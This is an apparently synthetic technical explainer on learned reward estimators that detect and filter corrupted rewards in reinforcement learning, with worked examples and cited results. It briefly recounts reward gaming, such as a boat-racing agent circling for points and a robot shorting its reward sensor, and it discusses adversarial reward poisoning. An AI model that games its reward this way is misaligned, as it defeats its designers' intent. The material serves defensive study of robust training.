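# Learned Reward Estimators That Filter Abnormal Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

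## How wrong rewards mislead a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The reward can be wrong because sensors fail, human raters lose attention, automatic graders misjudge answers, or attackers tamper with scores. One remedy is a learned reward estimator, a second neural network that predicts what the reward should have been, so that the training program can discard, replace or discount rewards that look wrong.

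### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation such as the joint angles of a robot or the pixels of a game screen. It takes an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network in modern systems, that turns states into actions. A good policy maximises the return rather than just the next reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

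The value function V(s) is the average return from state s onwards under a particular policy. The agent does not know this function in advance, so it keeps an estimate and corrects it after every step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the standard correction, the temporal-difference update, as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's estimate of the return from state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching the next state s′, the agent makes a fresh estimate, r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. It then moves V(s) towards the fresh estimate by a small fraction η of the gap between them. Suppose V(s) is 5, V(s′) is 6, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. A reward of 1 gives a fresh estimate of 6.4 and raises V(s) to 5.14. If a fault turns that reward into −20, V(s) drops to 3.04 instead. The error then spreads, because V(s) is used to update the value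 of every state that leads to s.

Q-learning applies the same kind of correction to Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and favors the action with the highest Q. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that serves as the value function. The critic learns by the update above. The gap in brackets also trains the actor, since a positive gap makes the action just taken more likely and a negative gap makes it less likely. A wrong reward therefore distorts the policy as well as the values.

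### True and observed rewards

The true reward is the number the designer intends for a given state, action and next state, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. When the two differ, for any reason, the observed reward is corrupted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. The paper also describes a real case, caused by a poorly designed score rather than a sensor failure. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and collecting a high score while losing every race.

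Write r for the true reward and r̃ for the observed one. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, treat r̃ as a random draw from a distribution that depends on r:

r̃ ~ R̃(r), where r = R(s, a, s′)

A faultless channel puts all the probability on r̃ = r. The formula requires two situations with the same true reward to have the same distribution of errors. The shower robot violates this restriction because its sensor fails in one place and works elsewhere. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition, in which the distribution of r̃ may depend directly on the state, the action and the next state.

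A reward can be random and still be correct, like a slot machine's payout. An agent that sees only the rewards cannot tell a random true reward from a fixed one with added noise. Many correction methods avoid this problem by assuming that the true reward is fixed for each situation.

### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is Gaussian noise, where the agent receives the true reward r plus a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. A robot's sensor can produce similar noise when its readings vary with temperature or lighting, two causes that Wang, Liu and Li (2020) mention in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. Every reward is then inaccurate, though most stay close to the true value.

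In occasional replacement, the agent receives a random number instead of the true reward with some probability ε, as when a sensor misses its target and returns a meaningless reading. *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards* (2021) lists such failed observations among the faults of rewards from real hardware. Romoff and colleagues simulated replacement with a uniform draw between −1 and 1, at values of ε up to 0.4. At that rate, about four in ten rewards carry no information about the true reward, and the rest are exactly right.

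A person who scores a robot's behaviour by hand will sometimes look away and miss a step. The agent then receives a reward of zero, whatever it did. This is called dropout to zero. Because zero is often a legitimate reward, a missing score looks the same as a real score of zero for achieving nothing.

Flips occur where the reward takes only a few values, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the binary case, the false-positive rate ρ₀ is the chance that a true 0 arrives as a 1, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the chance that a true 1 arrives as a 0. With more than two values, the probabilities form a table called the confusion matrix, which some methods use to undo the errors. The usual cause today is automatic grading. Developers train language models on mathematics problems with a program that checks the final answer, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy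 Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of how often such graders err. In one dataset, over 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right, often because the model had put a correct answer in an unexpected format. That figure is a share of the rejections, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of the right answers and could be much lower. Graders that are language models tend to err in the other direction. They accepted between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Outside mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same two rates to a vision model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer.

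The last kind of error is deliberate. An attacker who controls a sensor or a log of past rewards chooses the errors that do the most harm. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, assume an adversary who knows the whole problem, sees everything the agent sees, and may change a small fraction of the rewards by any amount. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a subtler attacker, who looks for the smallest change to the reward function that makes a particular policy the best one. An agent without a defence then adopts that policy.

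### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Gaussian noise centred on zero pushes rewards up as often as down, so over many tries the average observed reward for an action approaches the true one. But noisier rewards mean the agent needs more tries to tell which action is better. Suppose two actions have true rewards that differ by 0.1, and the agent compares their averages after trying each one N times. For the noise in that comparison to shrink to half the gap, the agent needs 8 tries of each action when the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 128 tries when the standard deviation is 0.4. Four times the noise therefore requires sixteen times the data. A long task requires even more data, because the noise in one reward passes into the value estimates of all the earlier states. Chen and colleagues warn that this sort of noise can make training fail if the value estimates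 are based on too few samples.

The other errors generally shift the average, and collecting more data does not remove the shift. Whether the shift does harm depends on its shape.

| Error | Average observed reward when the true reward is r |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise centred on zero | r |
| Replacement, with probability ε, by a uniform draw from −1 to 1 | (1 − ε)r |
| Dropout to zero with probability p | (1 − p)r |
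| Flips between 0 and 1 | (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)r + ρ₀ |
| Adversary | depends on the attacker's choice |

In these simple versions, replacement, dropout and flips on average multiply the true reward by a positive number and may add a constant. For flips, this requires ρ₀ + ρ₁ to be below 1. Chen and colleagues point out that a change of this form does not alter the best policy. It does weaken the signal, which slows learning. If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both 0.3, for example, the average gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer falls from 1 to 0.4.

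The added constant is harmless only if the agent cannot collect it more often by prolonging the episode. Suppose exiting a maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives 0. With ρ₀ and ρ₁ both at 0.1, the average observed reward is 0.9 for exiting and 0.1 for any other step. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that wanders forever collects an average observed return of 10, while one that exits immediately gets 0.9. This problem does not arise in mathematics grading, because each answer receives exactly one score.

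Real trouble starts when the errors fall unevenly, on some actions or situations more than on others. Maity and Mitra give a small example. In one state the agent can go left, for a true reward of +1, or right, for −1, and its prospects afterwards are the same either way. An attacker interferes one time in ten. Set the size of the false reward at 20, so that on those occasions left appears to pay −20 and right appears to pay +20:

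- Left averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.
- Right averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = +1.1.

The better action now looks worse by 2.2, although nine rewards in ten are correct. Maity and Mitra prove that ordinary Q-learning, under standard conditions on its step sizes, converges to these wrong values with probability 1, so the agent settles more firmly on the wrong action as it gains experience. An attacker who corrupts a smaller share of the rewards must use larger false rewards. To flip the ranking, the false reward must exceed 9 in size if one reward in ten is corrupted, and 99 if one in a hundred is.

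A reward of −20 is easy to spot among rewards of ±1, but biased errors may not be. For example, a language model might answer in a plain style, which is right 60 percent of the time, or in a padded style, which is right 40 percent of the time. The grader judges plain answers perfectly but accepts half of the wrong padded ones. Plain answers then average 0.6 and padded ones 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so training favours padding even though every reward is an ordinary 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors which depend on the content of the answer break their two-rate model. In that case, they treat the rates as effective averages, which leaves some bias.

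*RLNVR* (2025), which trains on engagement data from real users, argues that uneven errors are normal outside constructed examples, because feedback from people has systematic biases, drifts over time and follows no known distribution, while most methods assume either zero-mean Gaussian noise or an adversary with known limits. Wang and colleagues point out that human instructors who differ sharply in their feedback also produce a biased reward. A method must still assume something about the errors, since Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can rule out no form of corruption in advance cannot tell good rewards from bad.

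### Three uses of a reward estimator

A reward estimator predicts each reward so that the training program can compare the prediction with the observed reward. The residual is the observed reward minus the prediction, and a reward is abnormal if the absolute value of its residual is larger than a chosen threshold. An abnormal reward isn't necessarily corrupted, because it can be true but rare. Corrupted rewards can also be close enough to the prediction that they don't count as abnormal, like the grader's false 1s for padded answers.

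In the earlier update, V(s) was 5 and a fault had turned a reward of 1 into −20. Without an estimator, V(s) fell to 3.04, whereas the correct reward would have raised it to 5.14. Suppose the estimator predicts 0.8 and the threshold is 5. The residual is −20.8, and its magnitude exceeds the threshold, so the filter flags the reward as abnormal.

Discarding leaves the flagged reward out of the update, so V(s) stays at 5. The agent loses one step of experience, which does no harm. The danger is that discarding can also remove rewards that are correct but rare. In many tasks nearly every reward is zero, and an estimator trained almost entirely on zeros will flag the first real success as abnormal. Few published methods discard rewards outright.

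Replacement gives the agent the predicted reward instead of the observed one, which here raises V(s) to 5.12, close to the correct result. A program can replace only the flagged rewards or all of them. Romoff et al. and Chen et al. replace all of them, which removes the need for a threshold but makes the agent wholly dependent on the estimator. This dependence is a problem when errors are biased. In the left-or-right example, a network that learns the average of the observed rewards would end up predicting −1.1 for left, and replacement would then pass the attacker's distortion to the agent at every step.

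Reweighting keeps the observed reward but shrinks its effect on the update. With a weight of 0.05, the faulty −20 moves V(s) only to about 4.90. A rare true reward that is given a low weight still has a small effect on learning, as does a corrupted one. In the left-or-right example, a weight of 0.05 on every reward of size 20 brings the weighted average back to about +0.88 for left and −0.88 for right. This restores the correct choice, provided that the estimator has correctly identified which rewards to down-weight.

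## Training a network to predict the reward

A reward estimator usually trains on the same observed rewards as the agent, including the erroneous ones, because the true rewards are not available. It helps only if its predictions are closer to the true rewards than the observed rewards are. This depends largely on the network's inputs and on how training penalises its mistakes.

### The training loop

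After every step, the training program stores the state s, the action a, the observed reward r̃ and the next state s′. Once it has a batch of steps, it feeds each situation to the network and compares the output with the observed reward. A loss function turns the difference into a penalty, and the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average penalty. The observed reward serves only as the target, because a network that also received it as an input could copy it.

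In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agent takes 4,000 steps, the estimator trains on them for 40 iterations, and the agent then learns from the updated predictions. This cycle repeats 500 times. Adding a simple estimator lengthened a run only from 26 minutes to 30.

The estimator's first predictions are close to random, which can ruin the agent's early learning. Romoff and colleagues found that poor starting weights occasionally made training diverge. They therefore started the agent on a mixture of observed and predicted rewards, and moved to predictions alone over roughly the first fifth of training.

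An estimator can remove errors because it combines readings from similar situations. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the program cannot average a hundred readings of one situation. The network approximates this averaging by giving similar situations similar predictions. If a sensor misfires at random on one step in ten, most of the readings that influence a prediction are correct.

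### Choosing the inputs

The network can receive the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. Romoff and colleagues write the three resulting predictions as averages:

- R(s) is the average reward in state s, over the actions that the current policy takes there and the states that follow.
- R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, over the states that can follow.
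- R(s, a, s′) is the average reward for one particular transition.

Leaving out an estimator input that affects the true reward makes correct rewards look wrong. For example, a robot might earn 1 for a gentle movement and 0 for a violent one from the same state, with a policy that picks each half the time. An estimator that sees only the state predicts 0.5 for both, so every correct reward differs from its prediction by 0.5. If the program replaces rewards with predictions, both movements earn 0.5 and the robot has no reason to prefer the gentle one.

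This situation arises in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for robot control tasks. Some of its tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that the agent applies to the joints. The torques are the action, so the state alone does not determine the penalty. Romoff and colleagues replaced every reward with a prediction and compared the three choices of input on four tasks. These are the average returns without any added noise, over ten runs:

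| Task | No estimator | R(s) | R(s, a) | R(s, a, s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm reaching for a target) | −6.5 | −99.9 | −6.5 | −7.1 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 1,392 | 174 | 1,638 | 1,245 |
| Hopper (a one-legged jumper) | 1,855 | 1,820 | 1,828 | 1,832 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 2,341 | 2,347 | 2,447 | 2,456 |

On Reacher, the agent trained with the state-only estimator scored lower than random movement, which scores −43.1. On Hopper, the choice of inputs made almost no difference. Unneeded inputs can lower performance because the network must learn from data to ignore them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4, the state-only version did best on Hopper, scoring 1,794, compared with 1,697 for R(s, a) and 1,580 for R(s, a, s′).

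In Atari video games, by contrast, a reward often arrives several steps after the action that earned it, as when a shot takes time to reach its target. The latest action therefore gives little information about the latest reward. Romoff and colleagues argue that R(s) is adequate there and that more inputs would only make the prediction harder. They report Atari results only for R(s), without comparing it to estimators that take more inputs.

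The next state matters most when the same action can have different outcomes. If a robot throws a ball at a basket and scores half the time, R(s, a) predicts 0.5 for both a hit and a miss, while R(s, a, s′) can predict a different reward for each. The MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so s and a already determine s′. This may be why adding s′ brought no consistent gain in the table.

### What each loss makes the network predict

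Suppose the true reward in some situation is 1, but a faulty sensor makes 10 percent of observations read −20. If the network predicts c, its average squared error is:

0.9 × (1 − c)² + 0.1 × (−20 − c)²

The value of c that minimises this is the mean of the observations, which is −1.1, as for the left action in the left-or-right example. The average penalty is 39.7 at −1.1, where the network is somewhat wrong about every reading, and 44.1 at the correct answer of 1, where it is exactly right about nine in ten. The correct answer has the higher penalty because errors are squared, so a single miss of 21 gives a penalty of 441.

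If the network is trained with absolute error instead, the average penalty for predicting c is 0.9 × |1 − c| + 0.1 × |−20 − c|, which is 3.78 at c = −1.1 and 2.1 at c = 1. Raising c from −1.1 moves the prediction closer to nine of every ten readings and further from the tenth, so the penalty falls until c reaches 1. Absolute error therefore leads the network to predict the median, which would still be 1 if the faulty readings were −2,000 instead of −20.

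The third option is classification, which Chen and colleagues use. The program divides the range of rewards into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving a low probability to the bin containing the observed reward. In this example, the best output is 0.9 for the bin containing 1 and 0.1 for the bin containing −20. The program then picks the most probable bin, which gives the most common value, again 1.

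The median and the most common value win in this example, but they lose in others:

| Situation | Mean | Median | Most common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward 1, plus Gaussian noise | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| True reward 1, but 10 percent of readings are −20 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward 1, but 70 percent of readings drop to 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors; the true reward is 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

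In the third row, the mean is too small but still ranks this action above one that earns nothing. The median and the most common value rank the two equally. In the last row, the rewards are correct, and the agent needs the mean because it is trying to maximise an average. If it learned from the median instead, it would ignore a valuable gamble.

The choice of loss also matters more for replacement than for filtering. With a prediction of −1.1, a correct reward has a residual of 2.1 and a faulty one has a residual of −18.9, so a threshold of 5 still separates them. But with replacement, the agent receives −1.1 for an action worth 1.

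The Huber loss is the best known of the losses that lie between squared and absolute error. It is quadratic for residuals up to a limit τ and linear beyond it. In the sensor example, minimizing it gives a prediction of 1 − τ/9 as long as τ is below 18.9. A limit of 1 gives 0.89, a limit of 5 gives 0.44, and any limit of 18.9 or more gives the mean of −1.1. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how large the residuals from uncorrupted rewards can be.

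*Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2026) studies a wider family of such losses and notes that researchers have paid far less attention to errors in numerical labels than to errors in categories. It proves that for a linear predictor on fixed features, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The proof assumes that label errors average to zero, so it does not cover a sensor whose errors only make its readings too low.

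### When the network memorises the errors

Training with squared or absolute error leads a network to predict the mean or median reward when it must give similar predictions for many readings. A large network can instead memorize each stored reward, including the −20 on steps where the sensor failed. This reduces both kinds of error to zero, so switching between them does not prevent it. Every residual is then close to zero, so the filter flags nothing, and replacing rewards with the network's predictions still gives the agent the faulty values.

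Networks often learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) attributes this to the size of the weight adjustments. Correct examples dominate early training, but once the network predicts them well, they cause almost no further adjustment, while the wrong examples still cause large ones. In the sensor example under squared error, when the prediction is near 1, the correct readings cause almost no adjustment, while each reading of −20 causes one in proportion to its error of about 21.

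Image classification provides detailed measurements of the timing. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after giving between 20 and 80 percent of them a random wrong label. They then tracked how many wrong labels the network reproduced:

| Passes through the data | Share of wrong labels reproduced |
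|---|---|
| 5 | at most 3 percent |
| 10 to 12 | 10 percent |
| 18 to 23 | 50 percent |
| 200 | 96 to 98 percent |

After five passes through the data, the network still gave the true digit for 83 to 96 percent of the mislabelled images. With 40 percent of labels wrong, its accuracy on new images peaked at 96.5 percent after about five passes and fell to 65.9 percent by the end of training. *Reason to Rote*, a 2025 paper on arithmetic, reports the same pattern in language models. The models trained on a set of sums that included some wrong answers. At first they gave the right answer to nearly all of the sums with wrong answers, with a peak at about 4,000 training steps, and they memorised the wrong answers later.

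Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock. Each weight update used the entire dataset instead of a small sample, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label causes a larger adjustment than a correct one under this kind of training. Stopping early would then offer little protection against wrong labels.

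Errors that follow a pattern are a separate problem, because the network learns the pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried replacing 40 percent of the labels with the next digit up, so that some 3s were labelled as 4s. After a single pass through the data, the network already reproduced 21 percent of the wrong labels. It had learned to call some 3s 4s, whether or not their labels were wrong, and had memorised hardly any individual images. A grader that consistently favours padded answers would mislead a reward estimator in the same way, and no choice of when to stop training would fix it.

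These timings do not transfer directly to reward estimators, which predict different quantities and keep receiving new data. In the digit experiment, memorisation began after roughly 2,300 weight updates. If each of the 40 iterations in Chen and colleagues' schedule is a single update, their estimator has little time to memorise a batch before the next one arrives. An estimator that trains for hours on a fixed store of old rewards is much more likely to memorise them.

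A reward's residual is most informative when the network has not yet trained on that reward. A program can compute the residuals for each new batch before training on it, although the predictions then come from a slightly older estimator. Chen and colleagues instead train on each batch before predicting its rewards.

### Reducing the dependence on corrupted data

The most direct remedy is a small set of trusted rewards, such as a few hundred steps scored by a careful person. The program can train on them, but so few examples rarely cover a whole task. They may be more useful as a test, because the program can stop training when its predictions on them start to get worse. A held-out set of ordinary observed rewards can serve the same purpose if its errors are random, since memorising one set of random errors does not help to predict another. Waiting for the training loss to level off works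 less well. In the digit experiments, stopping there or at the end of training gave accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than stopping at the best point.

Another option is to train the estimator during a clean warm-up period, while the reward channel is still reliable, for example before a sensor wears out or before attackers can reach the system. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward Prediction for Representation Learning and Reward Shaping*, used a similar schedule to provide hints on the way to a goal when rewards were correct but rare. They trained a predictor with squared error on episodes from a randomly acting controller, and only then trained the agent. Their experiment shows that the schedule is workable, but not that it resists corruption. A weakness of training on random behaviour is that it seldom reaches the situations a skilled agent will encounter.

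If no clean data exist, the program can try to clean the data by trimming and refitting. It trains the estimator, removes the rewards with the largest residuals from the estimator's training data, trains again on the rest, and repeats. For example, if ten readings of one situation consist of nine 1s and one −20, the squared-error fit is −1.1. The −20 has the largest residual, and removing it brings the next fit to exactly 1. Removing a reward from the estimator's training data does not by itself remove it from the agent's update.

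Trimming relies on what *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis, that examples with a consistently small training loss are probably correct. If the network fits errors first, as in Liu and Lu's experiments, a small loss is no longer good evidence that an example is correct. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, recommends a loose threshold early in training, when the network has not yet begun to overfit the wrong examples and there is little need to drop many.

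Like discarding, trimming can remove a rare success. If the ten readings were instead nine correct 0s and one correct 1, from the only time the agent reached its goal, the first fit would be 0.1 and the 1 would have the largest residual. Trimming would remove this only example of success, and the estimator would then predict 0.

Using a smaller network or penalising large weights also limits how much the network can memorise. In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks too limited to fit every label often gave the right answer even for mislabelled sums. But a network that is too small will miss real detail in the reward, and the program will flag correct rewards as abnormal.

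### Falling behind an improving agent

An estimator learns from the states the agent visits, and the agent keeps reaching new ones as it learns. Suppose a robot that has only stumbled and earned rewards near 0 begins to run and earns 3 per step. The estimator has not been trained on states like this and may predict 0.5. The residual is then 2.5, which is large even though the reward is correct.

With replacement, the agent receives 0.5 for running, so it has little incentive to run until the estimator learns to predict a higher reward. With discarding, a threshold of 2 would remove the reward altogether. If the program also removes flagged rewards from the estimator's training data, the estimator never learns that running earns a high reward and continues to flag every successful step, which stops the agent from improving at all. Keeping flagged rewards in the data avoids this problem, but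 it also trains the estimator on corrupted rewards.

The estimator's inputs affect the lag. The true reward for a given (s, a, s′) stays the same as the agent improves, so old examples remain valid even if they don't cover the situations the agent now encounters. A state-only estimator has a further problem because R(s) is an average over the policy's actions, so old examples reflect an outdated average once the policy changes.

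Chen and colleagues found that ordinary cross-entropy makes the lag worse. It penalises all wrong bins equally, so a network facing an unfamiliar situation tends to predict the most common bin so far. They replaced it with ordinal cross-entropy, which multiplies the penalty by

1 + |predicted bin − observed bin| / (number of bins − 1)

With six bins, a prediction that is off by one bin raises the penalty by a fifth, and one that is off by five doubles it. A rare high reward therefore has more influence on the network. Under replacement, and averaged over several levels of corruption, this change raised the return from 852 to 2,127 on HalfCheetah and from 2,199 to 2,678 on Hopper. Chen and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah gained more because its episodes never end early. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, but a failing HalfCheetah keeps producing poor rewards until the time limit,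 and these far outnumber the few good ones. For a related reason, Chen and colleagues estimate the range of possible rewards from only the latest 20 batches.

Ordinal cross-entropy gives extra influence to surprising rewards, while a robust loss such as Huber limits their influence. A reward far above the prediction may be the agent's first success or a sensor fault, so choosing between the losses means guessing which is more common. Faster training has the same drawback as ordinal cross-entropy, since the estimator adapts quickly to new errors as well as new successes.

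## Flagging and discarding abnormal rewards

A filter that discards rewards uses the estimator only to decide whether the agent learns from a step or skips it. Rewards that pass the filter reach the agent unchanged. The estimator can therefore be fairly inaccurate, as long as faulty rewards lie further from its predictions than correct ones do.

### The filter as an algorithm

For every step the agent takes, the training program does the following:

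1. It records the state s, the action a, the observed reward r̃ and the next state s′.
2. It feeds the situation, without the reward, to the estimator and gets a prediction r̂.
3. It computes the residual, r̃ − r̂.
4. It compares the size of the residual with the threshold. If the residual is no larger, the step joins the agent's training data. Otherwise the program discards the step.
5. From time to time it retrains the estimator, either on all the observed rewards or only on the accepted ones.

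The faulty sensor reports −20 in one reading out of ten, and the true reward is 1. A predictor trained with squared error predicts −1.1, which leaves residuals of 2.1 for correct readings and −18.9 for faulty ones. Any threshold between 2.1 and 18.9 on the absolute residual therefore removes exactly the faulty readings. Retraining on the accepted rewards changes the residuals to 0 and −21, after which even a threshold of 0.5 works.

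A threshold of 2 would have failed at the start, because it rejects the correct rewards along with the faulty ones and leaves nothing to retrain on. A threshold of 20 also fails, because it accepts everything and retraining gives −1.1 again, although it would catch every fault if the prediction were already 1. It is safer to start with a loose threshold and tighten it as the predictions improve, provided that the loose one still catches the worst errors.

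The method also needs faulty readings to be a minority in each situation, not just overall. If a share q of the readings in a situation are −20 and the rest are 1, the mean is 1 − 21q. Correct rewards then have residuals of size 21q, and faulty ones have residuals of size 21(1 − q). When q exceeds one half, the correct rewards lie further from the prediction, and the filter removes them instead. Training with absolute error makes the threshold much easier to choose, because the prediction is exactly 1 as long as q is below one half, but the filter still fails above that. A sensor that fails 5 percent of the time across a building but 60 percent of the time in one corridor will cause the filter to remove the correct rewards in that corridor.

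### Choosing the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number in the units of the reward. If every true reward lies between −1 and 1, a program can reject −20 with a range check and no estimator. The estimator helps with readings that are possible in the task but wrong for the situation, such as a reward of 1 for a robot that has fallen over. A fixed threshold works if the designer knows the usual size of the residuals and that size stays about the same. In many tasks, though, the residuals grow during training. If predictions are off by 20 percent, the residual is 0.1 when a running robot earns 0.5 per step and 1 when it earns 5 per step.

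A scaled threshold adapts to this by flagging any residual more than k times the typical one. The standard deviation is the obvious measure of a typical residual, but large errors inflate it. If nine readings are 1 and a tenth is −20, the standard deviation is 6.3 and the −20 lies exactly three standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond three standard deviations misses it. The rule would also miss a reading of −2,000, because the standard deviation grows with the error. In general, if a share q of readings have the same faulty value and the rest are all equal, the faulty value lies √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the mean. That is about 10 when q is 1 percent, 3 at 10 percent and 2 at 20 percent.

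The median size of the residuals, which is 2.1 here, is a better measure. For Gaussian noise, multiplying the median by 1.48 gives the standard deviation, so the three-standard-deviation rule becomes a threshold of 3 × 1.48 × 2.1, or about 9.3, which is well between 2.1 and 18.9. The rule still works if the faulty reading is −2,000. The squared-error prediction then drops to −199.1, which raises the median residual to 200.1 and the threshold to about 890, still well below the faulty reading's residual of about 1,801. But the median can be too small when most rewards are zero and the estimator predicts them almost perfectly. The median residual and the threshold are then close to 0, and the filter flags every slightly unusual reward. A minimum threshold can prevent this. A network that predicts the spread of rewards as well as the average can also supply a separate scale for each situation.

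Another approach is to discard a fixed share of each batch, starting with the largest residuals. This avoids choosing a cutoff for the residuals but requires an estimate of the share of rewards that are wrong. If the program discards 10 percent of rewards and none are wrong, it loses the correct rewards that the estimator predicted worst.

A fourth way to set the limit comes from work on faulty observations, such as corrupted camera images. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) assume that the policy network's internal features for each action follow a bell-shaped distribution. They flag a state if it lies further from the nearest distribution than, say, 99 percent of normal states would. The designer chooses the false-alarm rate directly, but the actual rate matches it only if the assumption holds. During training,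 they remove flagged states only in the second half of the run and keep re-estimating the distributions from recent data. A reward filter could use both precautions, but they did not test them on rewards.

### What the agent loses with a discarded step

Q-learning agents usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample at random for training. Each step gives a separate update, so discarding one leaves the rest usable. Discarding a step also loses some correct information, because a faulty reward sensor doesn't affect which state followed the action.

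The damage is greater if the filter discards every example of an action in some region of the state space. The agent then never updates the value of that action there, and the network's estimate depends on what it has learned elsewhere. If that estimate is too high, the agent keeps choosing the action and the filter keeps discarding the results, so the error persists.

Many algorithms learn from several rewards at once. A three-step target for the value of the first state is:

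r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

Suppose every true reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the value of each state is correctly estimated at 10. The three-step target is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 7.29 = 10. If a fault turns r₁ into −20, the target falls to −8.9. Deleting the r₁ term gives 9.1, which is still wrong because it treats the reward as zero. The program can instead end the sum just before the flagged reward and use r₀ + γV(s₁), which is 10 again. This works well only if V(s₁) is accurate, and early in training it is not. The other options are to drop the whole target or to replace only the flagged reward with the estimator's prediction.

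Dropping every target that contains a flagged reward loses a larger share of the data as targets get longer. If the filter flags each reward independently with a probability of 3 percent, then 14 percent of five-step targets, 46 percent of twenty-step targets and 99.8 percent of 200-step episodes contain at least one flagged reward. An algorithm that learns from complete episodes therefore cannot discard every return that contains one.

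### Counting the false alarms

An accurate filter can still flag more good rewards than corrupted ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rewards are corrupted, and the filter flags 95 percent of the corrupted rewards and 2 percent of the good ones. It then flags 95 corrupted rewards and 198 good ones, so about a third of the flagged rewards are corrupted.

Whether this matters depends on what the program does with a flagged reward. Where rewards have only two values, it can reverse a suspicious reward instead of discarding it, turning a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The table compares the results for the same filter at two rates of corruption:

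| Corrupted rewards in 10,000 | Flags that are right | Wrong rewards left after discarding | Wrong rewards left after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 of 293 (32 percent) | 5 | 203 |
| 3,000 | 2,850 of 2,990 (95 percent) | 150 | 290 |

When errors are rare, reversing the flagged rewards doubles the number of errors, because false alarms outnumber real errors. Discarding them leaves just 5 wrong rewards but also removes 198 good ones. These false alarms are concentrated where the estimator predicts badly, such as in new states and after unusual outcomes, so discarding them can do more harm than losing a random 2 percent of the good rewards, which would hardly matter. If the agent reached its goal 50 times in those 10,000 steps, the rewards for all 50 successes could be among the 198.

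### True rewards that look like errors

Discarding can also make an agent choose the wrong action when no reward is corrupted. Suppose one action gives a reward of 20 in 5 percent of cases and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 0.5. The first is better because its average reward is 1. An estimator trained with squared error predicts 1 for it, so the zeros have residuals of −1 and the 20s have residuals of 19. With a threshold of 5, the filter discards every 20. The first action then appears to give no reward, so the agent chooses the second, which gives half as much on average. More data doesn't help, because the filter also discards each new 20.

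After filtering, the agent is estimating the average of the rewards that the filter accepts:

E[r̃ given that |r̃ − r̂| ≤ threshold]

If the filter flags a share f of the rewards, the average changes by:

f × (average of accepted rewards − average of flagged rewards)

For the faulty sensor, the change is 0.1 × (1 + 20) = 2.1, which moves the average from −1.1 to the correct value of 1. For the gamble, the change is 0.05 × (0 − 20) = −1, which moves the average from 1, the correct value, to 0. If the filter removes equal amounts from both sides, as with symmetric noise around a good prediction, the average does not change.

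Filtering out rare penalties may be the more dangerous case. Suppose a robot earns 1 for carrying a tray quickly but drops it one time in ten, for a true penalty of −20. Its rewards are identical to those from the faulty sensor, so the same filter deletes the penalties. The robot then learns that rushing is worth 1, when its average reward is −1.1.

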